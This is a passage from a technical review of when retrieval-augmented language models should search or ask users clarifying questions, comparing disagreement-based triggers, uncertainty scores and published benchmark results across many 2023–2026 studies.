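Always searching can be improved on mainly because retrieved documents sometimes do harm. A search can return passages about the wrong person or year, and a model may follow them even when it would have answered correctly without them. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a simple factual comparison that a model gets right from memory but wrong after reading irrelevant documents.

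They also give a condition for when a search is worthwhile. Let P_param be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, P_ret the chance that the search finds the right passages, and P_gen the chance that the model then reads them correctly. The system should search only if

P_ret × P_gen > P_param.

On HotpotQA's multi-step questions, an ordinary search put 61.9% of the needed passages among its top three results. If P_ret is 0.62 and the model reads good passages correctly 80% of the time, the left side of the formula, the chance of a correct answer after a search, is about 0.5. A search is then worthwhile only when the model's chance of answering correctly without it is below 50%. The formula assumes that the model never answers correctly after a failed search, which is too pessimistic. If the model still answers correctly 30% of the time after a failed search, the left side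 rises to 0.61.

A system can't observe P_param, so it uses agreement as a stand-in, which fails when all the paths repeat one mistake.

The last step of the loop can also fail when the model ignores good documents. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer throughout a question's source paragraphs with a false one of the same type, then paired each version with reasoning that supported the other answer. In one comparison, Qwen3 4B followed the reasoning instead of the paragraphs about 82% of the time. A system should therefore probably discard the old paths before the model answers again.

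### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, compared entropy-based search triggers with never searching and always searching. On Natural Questions, with Llama 2 7B, searching only when semantic entropy was high scored 5.9 points above never searching and 3.3 above always searching. A trigger that used token-level entropy scored 4.7 and 2.1 points above them, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant.

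These are preliminary results from a very short paper, which does not give the accuracies, the threshold or the share of questions that led to a search. Llama 2 dates from 2023. A current model knows more of the answers and may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, so the gain over either policy could be quite different.

Dey and colleagues propose a more elaborate system than the one they tested. They would train small predictors on the model's internal activations to estimate how often a fact appeared in the training data and how evenly that data was divided among competing answers. The system would search if the fact was rare and reason further if the data supported competing answers. They give no results for the predictors or for the choice between searching and further reasoning.

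Their example of missing knowledge is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club. A model that has never read the name can't work it out by reasoning. Their example of conflicting knowledge is the head coach of Chelsea. The training data may link the club to Thomas Tuchel, Graham Potter, Mauricio Pochettino and Enzo Maresca, and they give Maresca as the correct answer. They argue that a model could list these names and reason that the most recent one is right.

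But a search would also help with the question about Chelsea's coach, and would often be safer than reasoning. Reasoning can identify the latest coach in the training data, but not one appointed afterwards. Llama 2 came out a year before Maresca took the job, so its answers might split among earlier coaches and never include the correct name. A knowledge gap would then look like conflicting knowledge. A news report with a date would settle the question, unless the system retrieved an old article about Potter.

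The argument works better for facts that don't change. In the question about the Earl of Arran's grandfather, every path contained the necessary facts, and more reasoning corrected the error without new documents. A practical rule would depend on whether the answer could have changed since training, as well as whether the model knows several candidates. The experiment by Dey and colleagues can't test either rule, because semantic entropy may be high for both football clubs, and their trigger would then search in both cases.

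### Comparing answers across languages and models

In *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced Rowen, an early system designed to catch errors that a single model repeats across its answers. It looks for disagreement between languages and between models. ChatGPT first answers the question with written reasoning. It then rewords the question six ways and answers each version in English and in Chinese, while a second model, Qwen-Max, answers the English versions. Software computes the share of English answers that match their Chinese counterparts and the share that match Qwen-Max's, then takes a weighted sum of the two. If the sum is too low, the system searches Google and ChatGPT revises its first answer.

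Rowen raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 47.9% for plain ChatGPT to 59.3%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps to answer, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 75.6%. It searched for only 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 20% of the StrategyQA questions. A method that reworded questions in one language searched about as often but reached only 51.0% on TruthfulQA and 65.5% on StrategyQA, which suggests that Rowen's comparison across languages and models found more of the errors.

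The search probably doesn't account for all of Rowen's gain over plain ChatGPT. To gain 14.2 points on StrategyQA by searching for only 20% of the questions, Rowen would have had to correct its answers to at least 71% of those questions, net of any correct answers it made wrong. Rowen's prompt for ChatGPT's first answer also stressed accuracy and fact-checking, which may explain part of the gain. The main comparison includes other systems that search, but not a version of Rowen that searches for every question.

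Rowen's trigger was also less accurate than one might expect from the final scores. After tuning, it correctly classified answers as reliable or unreliable 59% of the time on TruthfulQA and 73% on StrategyQA. A rule that marked every answer unreliable would have done nearly as well on TruthfulQA, since about 52% of plain ChatGPT's answers to it were untruthful.

### How much the trigger contributes

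*Decide Then Retrieve* allows a more direct test because Chen and colleagues removed only the trigger from their system. The trigger averages the negative logarithm of the token probabilities in a single answer, rather than sampling several answers. At the strictest threshold, 0.001, the system searches unless the tokens have an average probability above 99.9%.

The system searches once with the question and once with a passage that the model writes, then keeps the documents that are close to both. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, averaged over five question sets.

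| Policy | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 22.83 | 31.87 |
| Always search, ordinary retrieval | 35.81 | 38.83 |
| Trigger, ordinary retrieval | 35.98 | 39.58 |
| Always search, double retrieval | 37.84 | 39.84 |
| Trigger, double retrieval | 37.87 | 40.27 |

The trigger adds less than a point in every comparison, and almost nothing for the smaller model. One reason is that it started a search for most questions, 92% with the smaller model and 84% with the larger. Double retrieval adds about two points for the smaller model and up to one for the larger.

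The trigger matters more when the model already knows many of the answers. On TriviaQA, the larger model scored 62.5% without searching and 64.6% when it always used double retrieval. With a looser threshold, it searched on 54% of the questions and scored 67.2%. On HotpotQA, the trigger lowered the smaller model's score from 37.3% to 36.5%. A trigger should therefore help most where answering from memory and searching have similar success rates but fail on different questions.

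Chen and colleagues also tried asking Qwen2.5 7B whether it needed to search. It answered yes for 0.1% of the questions, even though it got only 23% right from memory. This is good evidence for computing a score instead of relying on the judgement of a model that hasn't been trained to decide when to search.

### Accuracy against the number of calls

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were complete systems for deciding when to search, and 27 were uncertainty scores used to trigger a search. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

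In the table, lexical similarity measures how much the sampled answers resemble one another. AdaptiveRAG uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. DRAGIN searches whenever the model is about to write an important word that has a low probability. The averages weight the six sets equally.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average of six sets | Model calls | Searches |
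|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 63.6 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search | 49.6 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 50.4 | 64.0 | 41.2 | 39.1 | not given | 0.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2 | 64.6 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 49.6 | 62.8 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 66.6 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Rowen, both comparisons | 49.4 | 65.6 | 35.4 | 37.4 | 60.8 | 7.7 |

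On average, disagreement triggers were about one point more accurate than always searching. Each accuracy figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so a one-point difference on any single set could be chance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted several kinds of classifier to each score and reported the best one, which probably overstates the triggers' accuracy slightly.

TriviaQA again shows the clearest benefit. Always searching lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while using lexical similarity as the trigger raised it by a point over never searching and led to a search on only 22% of the questions. On harder sets, the triggers mostly learned to search every time. Nearly all of them did this on MuSiQue, another multi-step set, even though the model scored 10.6% without documents and 10.0% with them. No measure of disagreement among answers from memory could detect that the search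 was failing.

In the column for model calls, the figure for lexical similarity is always one plus the share of questions that led to a search, so it appears to leave out the extra samples needed to compute the score. With ten samples per question, the true figure would be about eleven. By this count, the disagreement trigger makes more model calls than DRAGIN. It is also less accurate on average.

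DRAGIN's lead comes from how it searches. It searches more than twice per question and writes new queries as its reasoning develops, which helps with multi-step questions. Its signal for when to search was weaker than lexical similarity, predicting whether the model could answer from memory with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.59 to 0.74. As in *Decide Then Retrieve*, the way a system searches affected accuracy more than the rule for starting a search.

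Rowen did badly here, with an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.51, but the test was probably unfair because Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a Llama model as the main model. Ding and colleagues had ruled out Llama for that role in their own experiments because its Chinese was weaker. The number of calls is more informative than this score. Ding and colleagues reported six to eight calls per question, but answering six rewordings in two languages and with a second model takes 18, not counting translation or comparison.

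Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted search triggers on one question set and applied them to another. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the systems tended to search more often than necessary. A developer who reuses a threshold on a different kind of question is thus more likely to run unneeded searches than to lose many correct answers.

### Varying the search as well as the reasoning

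All these triggers measure disagreement before the first search. Many newer systems alternate between reasoning and searching, so an early query can misdirect the rest of the path. If all the sampled paths begin with the same poor query, they may retrieve the same misleading page and agree on a wrong answer.

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, address this with a method called R2C. The system first answers the question normally, which produces a path of thoughts and search queries. R2C then creates alternative paths by choosing a step at random and making one of three changes:

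- It rewords the search query but keeps the thought behind it.
- It tells the model to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful, rethink and write a new query.
- It returns to the final answer and has the model check whether the documents support it and whether it fully addresses the question.

The system continues from the changed step to a new answer. The confidence score is the share of these new answers that match the original.

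Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five systems that reason and search, using Qwen2.5 7B and 500 questions from each of three datasets. R2C predicted whether an answer was correct with an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.743 for ordinary resampling, scored by the share of matching answers, and 0.575 for semantic entropy. With three alternative paths, R2C did about as well as the other path-based methods with ten, while generating about 700 tokens instead of 1,700.

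The likely reason is that the altered paths retrieve different documents. R2C retrieved about 25 distinct documents per question, compared with 15 for ordinary resampling. An answer that several paths reach from different sources is better supported than one they all take from the same page.

Soudani and colleagues used the score to decide when to withhold an answer. R2C made the right decision 80.3% of the time, compared with 74.3% for ordinary resampling. The five systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, so a rule that withheld every answer would have been right about 72% of the time. Ordinary resampling was therefore barely useful for this purpose, and R2C was moderately useful. In another test, R2C chose among the answers of all five systems and was correct 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the best single system.

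They didn't use the score to start another search, though it would suit that purpose. A low score means a different query could have changed the answer, and some of those queries were already run in the altered paths.

### When the documents disagree

A search can replace disagreement among the model's paths with disagreement among documents. For the Canadian question, one page may describe Borden's government and another Meighen's, both accurately. The system must then choose again whether to hide the disagreement or use it to decide whether to ask or search further.

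*Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides disagreement by keeping only one answer. The system forms several small groups from the retrieved documents and has the model begin an answer from each group. It then picks the answer most similar to the others and completes it. This can filter out an irrelevant page that affects only one group. But for factual questions, every group contains the top-ranked document, so the votes are not independent. For example, if that document covers only Borden, an answer naming Meighen may never win the vote.

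The same groups could help explain a split. If the model gives one answer whenever it reads page A and another whenever it reads page B, the disagreement comes from the pages. The system could then compare the pages' dates, which would settle the Chelsea question, or check whether they cover different periods, which would reveal the ambiguity in the Canadian one. If the answers vary even when the model reads a single page, the page is probably unclear or the model is misreading it.

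Searching can also make a model less likely to detect that a question is unclear. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them impossible to answer as written. One of the unanswerable questions is "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. A model passed if it asked for clarification or otherwise declined to give a definite answer.

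Search raised the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of appropriate replies to questions with missing context from 27.7% to 22.0%. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for part of that fall, but the average for the other eight also dropped, from 27.1% to 23.2%. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times per question, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while its handling of unanswerable ones kept getting worse.

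A disagreement trigger could therefore do harm on a question like the one about Georgia. If some paths answer Tbilisi and others Atlanta, the trigger starts a search, which finds good pages for both cities. The model may then choose one city and cite a source for it. The user gets a better-supported answer to a question they may not have asked, and no longer sees any sign that the question had two readings. To avoid this, the system should keep the original answers and check whether the documents rule any out. If two answers remain, it should state both or ask the user which reading they meant.

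### Models that learn when to search

Many systems now let the model decide when to search. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that plan their own queries and search repeatedly, and lists when to search as an open problem. Developers often train such systems with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and receives a reward when its final answer is correct.

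A reward for correct answers alone does not discourage unnecessary searches. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated Search-R1, a system trained with such a reward, and found that it searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory. Other researchers have added a penalty for each search, but a model can avoid the penalty by skipping searches it needs.

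AdaSearch trains a model to answer questions and to decide whether to search in separate stages. The model first practises answering both with and without search. Lin and colleagues then sample several answers from memory for each training question, and label the question as needing no search if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. Finally, they train the model to reason about a question and predict its label. In use, the model makes this prediction once, then either answers directly or begins to search.

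AdaSearch does the repeated sampling during training instead of during everyday use. The training data includes the correct answers, so the labels can depend on correctness instead of agreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a disagreement trigger would not start a search, but AdaSearch labels the question as needing one. The model still has to recognise similar questions later, and it may fail on topics unlike those in its training set.

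In experiments that mainly used models with 3 billion parameters, AdaSearch made better decisions about when to search than the other adaptive methods, but its answers were slightly less accurate than those from always searching. That is a reasonable trade if searches are expensive or expose private data.

An external trigger before the first search probably adds little to a model that has been trained well in this way. The trigger needs several extra answers to make a decision that the trained model can make without them, and even for models that lack this training, it was only slightly better than always searching. It is still useful to developers who can't retrain their model, especially on questions that the model often answers correctly from memory.

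The case for measuring disagreement is stronger after the model has searched. Two of the five systems that Soudani and colleagues tested, Search-R1 and ReSearch, had learned to search through reinforcement learning, and variation in their answers still indicated how reliable they were. For Search-R1, R2C predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, so the variation contained useful information about reliability that the trained model wasn't using. None of these experiments tested whether using disagreement to trigger further searches would correct a trained searcher's answers. But disagreement that persists after the model has read good documents is a stronger reason to ask the user than disagreement among answers from memory, because the search has already had a chance to fill any knowledge gap.

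## Experiments in which disagreement prompts a question to the user

Most experiments on whether asking the user helps share one design. Each test question has several readings, one of them intended. Researchers give the intended reading to a simulated user, usually a language model, but not to the system being tested. The simulated user replies if the system asks for clarification, and the system then gives its final answer. Researchers score that answer against the correct answer for the intended reading. For the Canadian question, the intended reading might be "in October 1920", so only "Meighen" would count.

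A useful trigger picks out the questions where asking the user improves the answer. Asking doesn't help if the model would have guessed the intended meaning anyway, or if it still gets the answer wrong once it knows what the user meant. The fairest comparison is therefore with a system that asks just as often but chooses at random which questions to ask about.

### Sampling the user's replies

Entropy over a model's answers mixes ambiguity with gaps in its knowledge. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to isolate the ambiguity by sampling the user's likely replies instead. Their method, Intent-Sim, has three steps:

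1. The model writes one clarifying question.
2. It plays the part of the user and replies to that question ten times, at a temperature of 0.5.
3. A smaller model groups replies with the same meaning, and software computes the entropy of the groups.

One example is the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. Four in five sampled replies specify awards won, so their entropy is 0.72 bits.

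The flashlight question has only one meaning, so the simulated replies should mostly agree and the system should not ask. For the Canadian question, the replies should split between the months before and after the handover. The score also stays low when one reading is much more likely than the others, as with "She's from Boston", which rarely refers to Boston, Georgia.

The method depends on the clarifying question. A model without information about the handover can't generate a question about it. The method also makes the model write a question every time, even when nothing is unclear, and that question can create the disagreement the method is supposed to detect. Few people who ask how many Grammys Houston has want to know about nominations, but when the clarifying question mentions nominations, some simulated users choose them.

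The published version of the study tests the method on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zhang and Choi had GPT-3.5 write the clarifying questions and replies used for the final answers, and gave it the list of possible readings. This setup tests the decision to ask separately from the skill of asking, but it also ensures that every question is about the right ambiguity.

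The table compares Intent-Sim with entropy over sampled answers, the usual disagreement trigger. AUROC measures how well each score identifies the cases that clarification would improve. The last two columns show the share of the total possible gain that a system gets by asking about the 10% of cases with the highest scores. Random selection would get 10% of the gain.

| Task | Model | AUROC, answers | AUROC, replies | Gain, answers | Gain, replies |
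|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (AmbigQA) | GPT-3 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 17% | 17% |
| Questions (AmbigQA) | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.501 | 13% | 6% |
| Questions (AmbigQA) | Llama 2 13B | 0.552 | 0.570 | 6% | 11% |
| Inference (AmbiEnt) | Llama 2 7B | 0.467 | 0.531 | 21% | 24% |
| Inference (AmbiEnt) | Llama 2 13B | 0.525 | 0.544 | 8% | 14% |
| Translation | GPT-3 | 0.531 | 0.512 | 11% | 13% |

Intent-Sim had the best AUROC of the methods tested in four of the six settings, but its scores were only 0.50 to 0.63. Its advantage over answer entropy was clearest on AmbiEnt and almost absent on AmbigQA. In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Zhang and Choi reported that the method doubles the gain of random selection when a system may ask questions in 10% of cases. The method reaches that level in only one of the six settings, and the average is about 14%. They left the claim out of the published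 abstract.

Clarifying every question raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA from 51.8% to 61.8%, so more than a third of its answers were wrong even after it had been told what the user meant. Clarification helped more with unusual readings. When Zhang and Choi gave every reading equal weight instead of favouring the common ones, it raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. GPT-3 is very old, and a current model would have fewer gaps in its knowledge, so ambiguity would probably account for a larger share of its errors.

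### Comparing programs by running them

A system that writes code can check whether its sampled programs agree by running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, so it doesn't need a language model to judge agreement. Comparing the code itself isn't enough, because programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and a small difference in code can change what a program does.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) asks the user a question when programs that a model writes for the same request give different outputs. The model writes some test inputs, and the system makes more by changing them slightly, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model also writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them all on these inputs. If any output differs, the system groups the programs by behaviour, shows the model one program from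 each group, and tells it to work out what in the request caused the difference and ask about that. For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", some programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, so the system asks which order the user wants.

Mu and colleagues tested this with people as well as a simulated user. The sampled programs disagreed on 140 of 427 short Python problems. Ten researchers, students and developers answered the questions about these 140, with three people assigned to each problem. The share of all 427 problems for which GPT-4's program passed all the tests rose from 71.0% to 80.8% with human answers and to 78.7% with a simulated user. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, reached 73.8%. If the whole gain with human answers came from the 140 problems, asking fixed about 30% of them.

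Both the participants and the simulated user could see the tests later used to grade the program, so their replies may have revealed the expected results. Mu and colleagues didn't include a control in which GPT-4 read the tests itself. On a version of the problems with about 100 tests each, human replies still produced a gain of 8.7 points, so they did more than help the model pass a few known cases.

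Much of the gain also depended on worked examples in the prompts. With three examples, questions to the simulated user raised GPT-4's average over four test sets from 68.0% to 75.8%, but with none, the average rose only to 68.6%. Disagreement identified the same kind of problem in both cases, but the model made little use of that information without examples to imitate, though a newer model might not need them.

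### Choosing the question that divides the candidates

Once a system has decided to ask, it can use its sampled solutions to choose the question. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a model sample candidate solutions and a few possible questions. The system works out which answer each candidate implies for each question, then asks the question whose answers divide the candidates most evenly.

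They illustrate the problem with the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list." The table shows how four programs like theirs behave when the list is [5, 7, 9]. Python counts positions from 0, so the 9 is at position 2.

| What the program returns | Search for 9 | Search for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the item is present | True | False |
| First position, or None if missing | 2 | None |
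| First position, or an error if missing | 2 | error |
| A list of all positions | [2] | [ ] |

Suppose the four are equally likely to be what the user wants, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The obvious question is whether the function should return a true/false value. It separates one program from the other three, so the expected reduction in entropy is

2 − (¼ × log₂ 1 + ¾ × log₂ 3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

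Asking whether a search for 9 should return 2 splits the four programs evenly, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no question can remove. Asking what the function should return when the item is missing removes both bits, because each program handles that case differently. The obvious question is the least useful of the three for this sample, but it would remove a full bit if half the programs returned a true/false value and half returned a position.

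The calculation treats every candidate as equally likely, even if the model assigns them very different probabilities, because Kobalczyk and colleagues reason that a particular user may want something unusual. They tested this on a game in which a model asked ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The model then listed its ten best guesses, and the correct animal earned 10 points in first place and 0 if it was missing. GPT-4o mini averaged 6.8 when the system treated the candidates as equally likely, 6.0 when it used the model's probabilities, and 5.5 when the model asked the first question it thought of. But the model averaged 6.6 when it wrote five questions and picked the best one by its own judgement, so most of the benefit didn't require sampling candidates.

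Equal weights work better for choosing which question to ask than for deciding whether to ask one. If nine programs return a position and one returns a true/false value, it may be best to return a position and ask nothing. Kobalczyk and colleagues' system always asks a fixed number of questions, and they leave two problems for future work, detecting ambiguity and knowing when to stop asking.

For code, the system asked about specific test cases. A yes-or-no question gave an input and an output and asked whether the output was correct for that input, while an open question gave only the input and asked for the output. The appendix to *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* gives the share of generated programs that passed hidden tests after four questions. In each pair of numbers, the left is for questions the model wrote without any selection, and the right is for questions chosen by how well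 they divided the candidate programs.

| Problems | Model | Before asking | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44–47% | 70.8 / 85.6 | 75.9 / 85.0 |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o mini | 70–71% | 79.6 / 81.5 | 83.5 / 83.8 |
| APPS (harder) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31–33% | 62.4 / 71.3 | 69.7 / 77.3 |
| APPS (harder) | GPT-4o mini | 35–36% | 62.9 / 75.3 | 75.1 / 87.2 |

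Choosing the question helped in every case, though very little for GPT-4o mini on the easier problems, where the model already succeeded most of the time.

These gains don't all come from resolving ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues selected problems that the models sometimes failed, whether or not the wording was unclear. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asks for a function that removes all elements occurring more than once, which might turn [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] into [3] or [4, 3, 5]. In others, the model may have written faulty code. The system discarded any program that failed a test case it had learned about, which would raise accuracy even on a clear problem. The replies came from running a correct program, so they were always right.

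Disagreement between programs is an imperfect sign of an unclear request, because programs can also disagree when the problem is hard. A hard problem with exact wording can produce ten programs with ten different bugs, and the system would then ask the user about behaviors that no reasonable person would want. If the question is about a specific input, the reply can still help filter out the faulty programs, but the user ends up testing the code.

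### Training a model on disagreement between models

Outside programming, there is usually no code to run. *CLAIM* describes a way to train a model to ask the user questions, using disagreement in place of human labels. It measures disagreement among five different models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B, rather than among one model's reasoning paths. Each model answers a query once, and software groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy.

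A query counts as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45 nats. A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so one differing answer is enough, whatever its cause. If four models name the right prime minister for March 1920 and one gives a wrong name, the query counts as unclear even though the user specified the month.

To catch such mistakes, a reasoning model also checks whether the query lacks anything essential. If its judgement conflicts with the entropy, another model decides between them. The two conflicted for 52% of the training queries, so the final labels depend heavily on a model's judgement of the wording.

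For each unclear query, DeepSeek-V3 writes three clarifying questions about different missing details, along with a simulated reply to each. The five models then answer the query again with each question and reply added, and the system keeps the question that reduces entropy the most. Suppose someone asks for coffee shop recommendations and all five models suggest different places, which gives an entropy of 1.61. If their suggestions still all differ when given the reply that the user wants outdoor seating, the entropy stays at 1.61. If four of the five agree when given the neighbourhood, the entropy falls to 0.50, a reduction of 1.11, so the system keeps the question about location.

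This score rewards questions whose replies make the models agree, and those aren't quite the same as questions that matter to the user. It also relies on one simulated reply per question, written by the model that wrote the question. Kobalczyk and colleagues instead average over all the replies a user might give, so one unusually specific reply can't make a question look better than it is.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 10,000 queries labelled this way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The trained model reads the query once to decide whether to ask, without using the other five. The table shows how often different versions made the right decision on three test sets.

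| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Trained on entropy labels only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Trained on the reasoning model's labels only | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Trained on both | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Trained on both, then reinforcement learning | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

The paper states that the versions trained on a single signal outperform untrained models, but on CLAMBER both did worse than the untrained Llama. Exactly half of CLAMBER's queries need clarification, so the version trained on entropy labels alone, at 48.6%, did slightly worse than random guessing. Disagreement between the models helped only when combined with a judgement of the query itself.

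About 88% of the queries in IN3 need clarification, so a system that asked every time would beat the fully trained model. CLAMBER is the better test, but the 65% result there is modest, since Qwen3 14B, an untrained model nearly twice the size, reached 62% without labels.

The evidence for choosing questions by entropy reduction is stronger. On CLAMBER, the model's questions addressed the right missing detail 62% of the time when its training questions had been selected this way, and 45% when they hadn't. The score for deciding whether to ask barely changed, falling from 62.0% to 60.4% without selection. So disagreement seems to have been more useful for choosing what to ask than for deciding when, although a language model judged whether each question matched the reference.

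An appendix compares the five models with repeated samples from one model:

| Test set | Queries that need clarification | Flagged by samples from one model | Flagged by five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 34.3% | 73.2% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 31.0% | 61.1% |

Samples from one model flagged too few queries on all three sets. This fits the earlier finding that a model may choose the same interpretation every time, which hides the ambiguity. The five models flagged too many on two sets. The figures don't show whether either method flagged the right queries, so they can't establish which is more accurate. None of the tests gave the trained model a reply to its questions and then scored its final answer, so they also don't show how much the questions would have helped.

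### Ambiguity partway through a search

All these systems decide whether to ask after reading the request, but some ambiguities appear only later. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the best-selling pickup from the maker of the "Mustang". If the Mustang is a car, the company is Ford and the pickup is a truck. But Fender makes a guitar called the Mustang, and a pickup is also the part of an electric guitar that detects the strings' vibration. Someone who has already settled on Ford would not notice that "pickup" has a second meaning. If all ten of a model's reasoning paths start with the car, they will agree, and a system that relies on disagreement will not ask the user.

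Park and colleagues have a model list the possible interpretations of a query before it searches, then look for evidence for each and give all the answers together. This can spare the user a question when there are only a few interpretations.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested whether models notice such ambiguities and ask about them. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions that each take several searches to answer, with 463 ambiguities among them. They created most of these ambiguities by removing or weakening an identifying detail in a clear question. One question concerns a video game by Pathea that "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The next step is to find the game's predecessor and its publisher, so an agent that picks the wrong title can keep searching without any sign of a mistake. If the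 agent asks which game the user means, the simulated user recalls that it won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards.

The best of eleven models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43% of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 40%. Gemini's score rose to 81% when the ambiguities were removed, so much of the difficulty comes from failure to resolve them. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity made the models much better at detecting it, but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

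Tao and colleagues also examined what the models did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. The table gives the average share of these steps that the models got past successfully.

| What the model did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

The model that most often searched and then asked did so at only 55% of the steps, and most models did so at fewer than a third. Tao and colleagues conclude that models which keep searching have often found several candidates already but fail to ask about that uncertainty. This is plausible, but the models chose when to search and ask, so they may have searched longest at the hardest steps. The lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that the extra searches did harm. The success rate after asking is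 also partly a result of the design, since the researchers wrote a clue for every ambiguity and checked that the clue would resolve it.

The disagreement in DiscoBench is among search results, and Tao and colleagues didn't sample several reasoning paths to detect it. A system could detect this disagreement by sampling a few possible next steps after each search, then ask the user for clarification if those steps concern different games. This would catch ambiguities that aren't apparent from the original question, if the search results mention both candidates. None of these studies tested this approach.

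Asking often and asking the right question were also separate skills. Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of them addressed the right ambiguity. MiniMax M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 79% of its questions addressed the right ambiguity. An external trigger would help a model like Qwen more, because it rarely asks but its questions are usually the right ones.

### What simulated users leave out

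Real users often lack the missing information that a simulated user always has. Someone who asks for a search function may never have thought about what it should do when the item isn't found, so they may be unable to answer the best question in the worked example. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may reply wrongly or say "I don't know", but they treat this as random noise and leave it out of their calculations. Such replies are unlikely to be random, because the questions that divide the candidates best may often be about technical details, which inexperienced users are least able to settle.

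Real users can also reply vaguely. Someone asked which part of 1920 they mean might write "around the time of the election", and the system would then have to decide whether to ask again. In Tao and colleagues' benchmark, the simulated user's clue is always specific and true. They note that this simulated user may not capture how varied and unpredictable real replies are.

The study by Mu and colleagues comes closest to checking simulated users against people. Human replies led to slightly better programs than simulated ones, and the researchers take the small difference as evidence that the simulation is realistic. But the participants were experienced programmers who had agreed to answer every question, and they inferred from the tests what the imaginary user wanted. The study therefore shows that a language model can interpret tests about as well as these programmers can, but not how people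 respond to a list of questions when they want a program.

Some users would leave when asked a question. Suppose asking raises the success rate from 56.5% to 93.4%, as the DiscoBench figures suggest, and anyone who leaves gets no answer. Asking would then help fewer people than guessing if more than about 40% left. Few questions are likely to make that many people leave, but the margin is much smaller where asking helps less. When Zhang and Choi clarified every question for GPT-3, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%, a gain that would disappear if 16% of users left. A system can reduce this risk by giving its best answer along with the question, so that users who don't reply still get an answer.

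## What extra samples and questions cost, and when they are worth it

A system that acts on disagreement needs computing power for the extra paths and makes the user wait. If it asks a question, it also takes up the user's time and patience. Many of the gains measured so far are only a few points of accuracy, so these drawbacks can decide whether a trigger is worth using.

### Counting calls and seconds

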